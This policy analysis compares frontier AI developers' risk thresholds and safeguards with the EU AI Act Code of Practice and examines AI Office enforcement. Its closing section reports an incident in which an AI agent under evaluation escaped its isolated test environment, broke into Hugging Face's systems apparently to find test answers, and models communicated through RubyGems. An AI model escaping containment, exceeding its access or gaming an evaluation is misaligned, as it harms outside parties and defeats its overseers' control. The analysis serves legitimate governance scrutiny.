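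It is less clear which acceptance criteria Google and xAI use. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 22 September 2025, and xAI published its Risk Management Framework on 20 August. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) and its companion *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) compare both frameworks with the Code's measures. But these outside comparisons do not show that either company gave the AI Office the same text it published.

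Microsoft has also published a framework. Mistral AI promised one at the Seoul summit in 2024 but had not published it when SaferAI did its research for *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Mistral may have sent a Framework to the AI Office without publishing it, since Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish a summary only where necessary.

### Thresholds in the companies' own words

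The table gives one threshold for each of four signatories. Anthropic's comes from version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (8 July 2026), and OpenAI's comes from the Frontier Governance Framework. SaferAI quotes the wording of Google DeepMind and xAI, except for xAI's limit on lying, which *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI |
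|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Significant help for people with "basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical or biological weapons | Cyber tier 2: "substantial capability uplift to small organizations", for example by automating attacks | AI research "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Lies more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty |
| Measurement | Evaluations and other evidence, with no fixed score | Scores set in advance, then a "holistic judgment" | Evaluations and other information, such as how much AI speeds up the company's own research | The MASK score |
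| Safeguards | Automatic filters, vetted access, adversarial testing, security controls | Measures suited to the model's capability, with no list for the tier | Stronger security, set by RAND's scale | No release above the limit |
| Severity | "catastrophic damages" | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident | "severe harm" | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage, for misuse only |
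| Probability | None | None | None | None |
| If safeguards fall short | Disclosure, with delay only in certain situations | No deployment | No firm commitment to stop | Possible temporary shutdown |

OpenAI's cyber tier fits the extortion scenario well, since a group of ten criminals is a small organisation. But a reader cannot tell whether a model that raises an attack's success rate from 2% to 3% gives "substantial" help. To decide, OpenAI first runs tests with threshold scores set in advance. A low score can help rule out that the model has reached the tier. Since a high score does not prove that it has, OpenAI then considers further evidence, such as experts' attempts to misuse the model. The thresholds may make the tier measurable, as Measure 4.1 requires, but OpenAI left them out of the public summary.

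Companies have come closer to numerical criteria for AI that speeds up AI research. According to SaferAI, one of OpenAI's thresholds is met when a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months in a row. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress. In its example, developers triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms in a year, a ninefold combined gain. At double that rate, they would make two years of progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). It must also be plausible that automated research caused much of the increase. Alternatively, Anthropic would consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five.

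Even a numerical threshold leaves a lot to judgement. In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that a constant or slowing rate of progress would not count, even if progress would be far slower without AI. For example, if AI doubled the pace while a chip shortage halved it, the model would not have crossed this part of the threshold. Anthropic reasons that such a trend may well continue instead of accelerating, but admits that the threshold has been hard to put into practice.

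The thresholds for harm differ even within one company. SaferAI reports that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework includes any single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. These lower thresholds probably come from SB 53, since the Code sets none. A EUR 2 billion loss from an attack on a payment system would count under the newer framework but not the older one. The extra EUR 20 million a year from extortion would probably not count under either, because no single attack comes near the threshold.

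OpenAI's figures define which harms it covers but don't limit how likely those harms may be. Two companies could use the same definition and still have very different acceptance criteria, if one accepted a 1 in 10 chance of such an incident each year and the other accepted 1 in 10,000.

### Gaps in the specified risks

OpenAI's public summary has three tiers each for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of only the first three risks, and describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory. Measure 3.4 of the Code requires an estimate for every systemic risk, and Measure 4.1 requires tiers for all four specified risks, so judging by the summary, OpenAI does not fully meet either measure. The full Framework, which goes to the AI Office, could contain a provisional tier for manipulation.

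OpenAI argues that monitoring after release and other safeguards around the model are better suited to manipulation than tests before release. This is plausible for influence campaigns, which may consist of thousands of messages that look harmless one by one. But a company still needs a criterion for how good its monitoring must be before it releases a more persuasive model. METR's template also lacks such a criterion.

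SaferAI found that Google DeepMind was the only one of 12 companies to cover cyber offence, CBRN, manipulation and AI research together. But Google DeepMind describes its capability levels for misalignment as exploratory and says "we do not associate them with explicit risk acceptance criteria". Misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, is a central part of loss of control, for which the Code requires such criteria. If the company gave the AI Office the same text, it would have good reason to object.

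xAI does have a limit that bears on loss of control, namely the 50% on MASK. Because lying is a propensity and not a capability, the limit could be part of a tier under the Code but could not replace one.

Cohere, another signatory, explicitly excludes radiological and nuclear risks and autonomous AI from its framework. It considers the research on them too immature, with few clear accounts of how the harm would happen. Under the Code, that is not a valid reason to exclude a specified risk. Cohere would have to add the missing risks if it placed a model with systemic risk on the EU market.

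### When safeguards fall short

OpenAI's wording comes close to the Code's duty not to proceed. If the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI will not deploy the model unless it adds safeguards that reduce the risk enough. This commitment covers only deployment, but OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also requires sufficient safeguards during development for a model that reaches a "Critical" threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

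In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic made a broader promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks at acceptable levels. It dropped that promise in version 3, in February 2026. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

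Anthropic now has two lists of safeguards for each threshold. It expects to put the first in place whatever its competitors do. The second contains recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic will not promise to follow alone. For the chemical and biological threshold in the table, it expects to implement both lists.

Anthropic's recommendations for the industry and its own plans differ more for novel weapons. That threshold concerns a model that could help a well-funded team develop a weapon capable of causing an event at least as bad as COVID-19. The model would have to be able to replace one of the few hundred world-leading specialists whom the team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic recommends that the industry protect such a model even against well-resourced attackers, which would probably require security at about level 4 on RAND's scale. Anthropic itself plans to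 apply safeguards at least as strong as its existing ones to a wider range of uses, and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to such threats.

Anthropic describes its recommendations as what is needed to keep catastrophic risks "reliably low". A company that plans to do less than it recommends will find it harder to convince the AI Office that its risks are acceptable. It could reply that a risk can be acceptable without being reliably low, but it would then have to explain the difference.

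Anthropic still promises to delay development and release in two situations. Both concern models that have crossed its threshold for automated AI research:

- Anthropic is clearly ahead. It must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay as needed until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- There is strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safety measures. Anthropic will then match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and will delay until it can.

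Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, the case that led Anthropic to change the policy. Anthropic says it would also "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. If a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

The Code makes no exception for close competition between developers. For a model on the EU market, Anthropic has to find the risks acceptable under its Framework, even if its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy would let it go ahead. To reconcile the two documents, Anthropic could either apply stricter criteria under the Code and stop in cases where the policy does not require it to, or decide that a risk is acceptable because other companies' models already create most of it.

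Anthropic has a procedure for using the second argument. If it considers the risk from the whole industry high but justifies going ahead partly because its own share is small, it must explain this in a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. It must compare its models and safeguards with competitors', set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company.

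This would make the reasoning unusually open, but it would not settle whether the reasoning satisfies Measure 4.1. The measure does not expressly forbid comparisons with competitors, but if the AI Office rejected the comparison, Anthropic would have to stop even if its competitors continued.

In its Risk Reports, Anthropic also explains whether a model's benefits justify its risks, which is a different test from the Code's. Anthropic could cite the benefits as part of its justification under the Code, but the AI Office would still need some idea of the size of the risk they were meant to outweigh.

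Critics have focused on the pledge Anthropic dropped. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company no longer promises to hold back potentially unsafe models if another company has released one first. That is a fair description of the close race, but GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard, so the change matters mainly for future models. Changing a voluntary policy does not remove an EU signatory's duty under Measure 4.2, so *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* goes too far in describing the case as a failure that current laws cannot address. But the company still decides what is acceptable, so the duty may prevent little.

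### Safeguards that depend on competitors

Anthropic's old pledge already had an exception in version 2.2, from May 2025, which let the company lower its required safeguards if another developer reached the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection. According to SaferAI, OpenAI also has a clause that lets it judge its safeguards against competitors' practices, and Google DeepMind added one in September 2025. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has no such clause, so the document OpenAI wrote for regulators may set a stricter rule than its voluntary policy.

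The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has defended this kind of flexibility on the grounds that a company with fixed thresholds may lose business to a less careful competitor. If users move to the competitor's model, the fixed threshold may even increase the total harm. This is a serious argument against expecting one company to stop while others continue.

Two companies can use each other's models as an excuse for inaction. Suppose each has a model that would add EUR 20 million of extortion damage a year if it were the only one available. If either company withdrew its model, criminals would switch to the other, and the damage would hardly change. Each company can truthfully say that its own model adds almost no damage, so neither strengthens its safeguards, although the damage would fall if both did.

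A fixed baseline reduces this problem. In CBRN tier 2, OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices with the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests a comparison with the best AI models of 2023. A competitor's new release does not change either baseline. Google DeepMind compares its models with what is "widely available", so the same model may seem less dangerous after a rival's release. Companies that use a fixed baseline can still undo its effect by relaxing safeguards in response to a competitor.

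### From threshold to release

A threshold affects a model's release only if the company applies it to that model. About a week after xAI adopted its 50% limit on lying, it released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that scored 71.9%, according to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. But according to the article, the risk of losing control is arguably greater with a model that carries out tasks by itself.

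xAI may have had a good reason to treat coding models differently, since a test of honesty in conversation may be a poor guide to how a model writes software. But an exemption is much more convincing if the company writes it down before it sees the score. A provider that decides afterwards which models a limit covers loses the advantage that CSET sees in setting criteria in advance. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a result that the article puts at 49%, just within the limit.

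OpenAI says it has treated some models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. It also treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better tools and instructions. These practices provide a safety margin without setting it as a percentage. In the extortion scenario, a company taking this approach would prepare for a 5% success rate if it could not tell whether its model raised the rate to 3% or 5%.

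Companies can also change their thresholds. SaferAI reports that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but that xAI had removed them from the final version by August 2025, after Grok 4 exceeded the cyber thresholds on its release in July. xAI also replaced several firm commitments with statements about what it "may" do. In February, for example, it promised outside testing of its safeguards, but the August version contained no such promise.

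Google DeepMind's thresholds became less precise when it revised its framework in September 2025. It had defined one level as AI research progressing at, for example, twice the 2020–2024 rate, but the revised version referred only to "historical rates". It also merged two cyber thresholds that had numerical benchmarks into one that had none. SaferAI accepts that such changes may reflect what a company has learned, but outsiders cannot tell whether they do unless the company publishes its reasons. A signatory that changes its Framework must explain the change to the AI Office, but not necessarily to the public.

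Anthropic revised its thresholds in April, May and July 2026 and publicly listed the changes each time. It also gave its reasons for the July change to the research threshold. OpenAI has promised to publish, within 30 days, its reasons for any material change to the Frontier Governance Framework. Public explanations make it easier to notice that a threshold has been weakened, but they don't reverse the change.

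### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

SaferAI's study is the most detailed comparison of what companies have written. The researchers scored 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, each from 0 to 100%, and published their reasons for all 780 scores. Seven of the 12 companies have signed the Code or its safety chapter:

| Signatory | Overall score | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
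| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% |

The other five are G42, Meta, NVIDIA, Magic and Naver. Overall scores range from 8% to 34%, and the median is 18% both for all 12 companies and for the seven signatories.

The second column is closest to the subject of Measure 4.1. It covers whether a company has defined how much risk it tolerates and derived its thresholds from that. Meta scored highest on defining a risk tolerance, with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%.

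Companies scored higher when a verbal description was enough. Meta scored 75% for naming the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, and xAI scored 50% for its figures of 100 deaths or $1 billion. But no company scored more than 10% for a tolerance that combined probability with severity. The marking was not strict, since Meta earned its 10% just for hoping to encourage research on quantifying risks and benefits.

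No company set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse either. Such a target could be that at most 1% of attempts to get past a model's refusals succeed. SaferAI also checked whether companies had argued in advance that each combination of capability and safeguards would keep the risk within the tolerance. Google DeepMind scored highest, with 50%, for linking its security levels to what a thief could do with a stolen model.

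Risk modelling was a little more developed. Meta and xAI published concrete scenarios, and xAI broke the development of a biological or chemical weapon into five steps. But no company published a probability or severity score for any of its risk models. Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of harms from "low" to "very high", and NVIDIA multiplies its ratings for likelihood, severity and how easily a problem can be observed, but neither connects these ratings to its scenarios.

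These results do not show that signatories have broken the Code. The Code does not require a risk tolerance, and companies send their risk estimates to the AI Office in Model Reports that the public may never see. SaferAI scores companies against the proposal by Campos and colleagues, several of whom work at SaferAI, so a company that disagreed with that approach would score badly for not following it. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates that came third with 24%.

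For the two highest scorers, Anthropic and OpenAI, the study leaves out the documents most relevant to the Code. SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which still contained the pledge to pause that Anthropic later removed. It chose that policy over the Frontier Compliance Framework because it found it more comprehensive. For OpenAI, it scored the Preparedness Framework instead of the Frontier Governance Framework. The scores are therefore better evidence of what companies were willing to promise publicly than of what they now tell the AI Office.

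SaferAI gave credit for having a process regardless of its quality, so a company could score well with a threshold far too high to catch a dangerous model. A written promise may also differ from what a company does. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests and risks, even though it had committed to sharing evaluation results. Other companies may do more than they publish. Under SB 53, California can fine developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks, which gives companies a reason to avoid precise promises.

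The ranking also depends on the method. SaferAI scored Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%, while AI Lab Watch, a project that also counts evidence from outside the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The finding that no company combines probability with severity is more reliable, because it depends much less on how the researchers weighted their criteria.

SaferAI also calculated the score of a company that matched its best competitor on every criterion. Such a company would score 54% overall and 75% for governance, where companies can adopt practices from banks and airlines, but only 39% for risk analysis and evaluation. It would have clearer thresholds and better-defined responsibilities than any of the 12 companies, but would still not state the highest probability of catastrophe it would accept.

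## Who checks whether a provider's criteria are strict enough?

The AI Office is the only outside body certain to see a provider's acceptance criteria in full. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, which the Office is part of, has also been able to investigate and fine providers of general-purpose models.

### What the AI Office and the public see

Measure 1.4 entitles the AI Office to the complete Framework and every update to it. Under Measure 7.7, the provider also gives the Office its Model Report and may remove only what national security laws require it to remove. An American provider that tests its model on classified nuclear material might therefore have to leave out some of the results.

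The justification for accepting a risk must still hold after release. In the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, Measure 7.6 requires an update when the provider has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the justification. Examples include a serious incident or near miss with the model or a similar one, and new evidence that the original tests were a poor guide to the real world. The provider must then repeat the full assessment, including the decision on whether the risks are acceptable, and explain the changes in a changelog. If the provider changed the model itself, it must do all this before releasing the change. Otherwise it has "a reasonable amount of time", which could mean days or months.

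The public sees much less. When Measure 10.2 requires a summary of a Model Report, the summary needs only a high-level description of the assessment results and mitigations, and can omit the reasons for accepting the risk. A researcher who suspects that a company has set its tier too high may therefore be unable to read the company's justification.

Independent evaluators could show that a model has gone past its provider's tier, but their tests cannot show whether the provider set the tier in the right place. After release, Measure 3.5 requires the provider to give an adequate number of evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer. The provider may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally may not delay their findings for more than 30 business days.

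### What the Commission can do

Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can require a provider to produce documents and other information that show compliance, according to Mondaq's legal commentary *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If this information is insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can also interview company staff, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). In extreme cases, it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

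The maximum fine for a provider of general-purpose models is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The EUR 15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below EUR 500 million. A company with a turnover of EUR 20 billion could face a fine of up to EUR 600 million.

### Could it reject a tier as too lax?

Neither the Act nor the Code sets an acceptable level of risk, so the AI Office cannot reject a provider's tier for exceeding a set limit. It can still object to a Framework that omits a required tier or a justification for its criteria.

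The Commission could also test the model. Suppose a provider has set a tier at eight-hour hacking challenges and reports that its model can solve only five-hour ones. If the Commission's testers get the model to solve twelve-hour challenges, the provider has failed by its own standard, whether or not eight hours was the right place for the tier.

It is much harder to object to a provider that has followed every step but accepts a lot of harm. For example, a company might estimate EUR 5 billion of extra extortion damage a year, report the figure openly and argue that its customers gain more than that. The AI Office could reply that a risk tier allowing this much damage is not "appropriate". It could also leave the Code aside and argue that the company has not mitigated its risks as Article 55 requires.

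Both arguments rest on general wording, and a company facing a fine of hundreds of millions of euros would have strong reason to contest them in court. It could point out that the drafters removed an explicit reference to guidance on the unacceptable level of risk. The Office would probably win a case against an absurdly high limit, but it might well avoid challenging one that was only somewhat too high.

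The AI Office could strengthen its position by publishing guidance on the level of risk it would regard as unacceptable, at least for harms where estimates are most advanced, such as cybercrime. Signatories recognise in a recital that they must interpret the chapter in accordance with "any AI Office guidance on the AI Act". A company could object that guidance cannot create a limit missing from the law. But if its own limit were much higher, it would have to explain why, which it does not have to do now.

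The guidance that officials have described so far concerns how to evaluate models, not how strict the criteria should be. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has spoken of advising companies on how to evaluate their models and how long that takes. She also referred to recommendations from the Act's scientific panel of 60 experts. Better evaluations would make it clearer which tier a model has reached, but companies could still set the tiers wherever they liked.

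### The first requests

Mätzler, a partner in a firm that represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but the news was already out on the 26th. Mätzler describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

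In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Virkkunen said the Commission's safety questions covered how companies stop people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. She did not name the recipients, but said some providers had received no request because the Commission had been in close contact with them for months.

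According to Euractiv and Mondaq, more than 30 companies received requests about copyright and training data, which were separate from the safety questions. Some later reports, including Arab48's, give the impression that the safety questions went to more than 30 companies.

The questions Virkkunen listed are about safeguards and outside scrutiny, so a provider could answer all of them well without explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. The letters may have covered more, since Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their duties under Article 55, which include assessing and mitigating that risk.

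These were "simple" requests, the mildest kind. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for failing to reply, according to Euractiv. The Commission is also building secure test environments so that it does not have to rely on companies' own results, etailment reports, but it may need the companies' cooperation to use them. EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético* reported that in July the Commission was still negotiating with Anthropic over how to test the company's Mythos model, although Anthropic had already let the EU's cybersecurity agency examine it.

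### What became of the chairs' recommendations

The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the safety chapter warned in July 2025 that the Code would not be enough without a stronger regulator. They wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 in the whole team that implements the Act. They also called for much higher pay for technical staff and faster hiring, following the example of the UK's AI Security Institute, which had recruited from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

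A year later, AP reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people. The chairs' targets were for total staff, so the increase alone does not show how close the Office is to meeting them. The workload could be large. If ten providers each released four models a year, the Office would receive up to 40 Model Reports, each covering at least four risks, not counting updates. Someone would need the skill to examine the risk model behind each one in detail.

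The chairs also requested a dedicated whistleblowing channel, and the Office now has a whistleblower tool. This matters for acceptance criteria because employees may know how a company really chose its tiers. According to Mätzler, the Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. This falls somewhat short of the foresight unit the chairs proposed, whose staff would have followed frontier developments instead of working to urgent deadlines.

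The chairs recommended reviewing the Code regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates in very rare cases. On that schedule, the first review would be in July 2027. A review would be the obvious time to restore the link between acceptance criteria and official guidance.

### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 tested these arrangements. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that on 9 July, OpenAI began an internal evaluation of how well its models could exploit software flaws. An agent found an unknown flaw in a server that supplied software packages to the test environment and used it to reach the internet. It then broke into Hugging Face's production systems, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions.

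Arnold and Llerena (2026) recount in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one. OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards to find the limits of the models' abilities. "We got lucky this time," Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told The Next Web. She called the attack a warning about two of the four specified risks, presumably cyber offence and loss of control.

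The Code has two sets of duties for such a case:

| Duty | Deadline | New decision on acceptability? |
|---|---|---|
| Initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach | Five days after the provider learns of its model's involvement | No |
| Interim reports | At least every four weeks until the provider resolves the incident | No |
| Final report, with the root cause | 60 days after the provider resolves the incident | No, but the provider must assess and mitigate related systemic risks |
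| Update of the Model Report | "A reasonable amount of time" | Yes, if the incident materially undermined the justification |

OpenAI seems to have met the first deadline. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI announced its models' role on 21 July. Commission officials said OpenAI had informed them before the news became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI therefore reported in time if it learned of its models' role on 16 July or later. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the incident reportable under the Act but warns that future ones may not be.

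Measure 7.6 would very probably also require OpenAI to make a new acceptance decision for GPT-5.6 Sol, unless its justification had already allowed for an escape from the isolated test environment. That environment was itself a safeguard, and the incident showed that it could fail. OpenAI could argue that the attack happened only because it had removed the model's other safeguards, so its reasons for accepting the risk of the public version still hold. But the Code's glossary generally counts versions with few or no safeguards as part of the model when a provider assesses systemic risk.

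The unreleased model may have had no Model Report to update, since a report is due only when a model goes on the market. Measure 4.2 nevertheless allows a signatory to continue developing or using a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, and Measure 1.2 requires it to take serious incidents into account throughout. *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (Huxiu, 2026) reports that OpenAI staff had noticed unusual communications during tests in May but let training continue, so the company may have had an earlier warning.

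Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers models before their release. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* states that research and development before release are outside the Act, and Huxiu's analysis concludes that an unreleased model may therefore escape the duties altogether. Hardwareluxx, citing Euronews, reports a Commission official's view that the Act can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market. Article 55 partly supports the official, because it expressly covers systemic risks that stem from development. If the narrower reading is right, a signatory's promise to halt the development of a dangerous model before release is voluntary, and the Commission cannot enforce it with fines.

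Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into outside organisations during tests. According to Hardwareluxx, the Commission had found the companies' voluntary accounts insufficient but had not established a breach of the Act.

In a less serious incident before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's models also used RubyGems, a platform for software developers, to communicate. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI sent no formal report about this, and the Act does not make clear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. The duty to update Model Reports under Measure 7.6 has a lower threshold, because a near miss can be enough to undermine a justification. A company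 could therefore have to reconsider whether its model's risks are acceptable even if it has no duty to report an incident.

The public accounts of the Hugging Face case cover OpenAI's notification, the Commission's questions and the security improvements AI companies have made since, but not whether OpenAI applied its acceptance criteria again. OpenAI could have repeated the whole assessment and sent the AI Office a new justification without publishing any of it.
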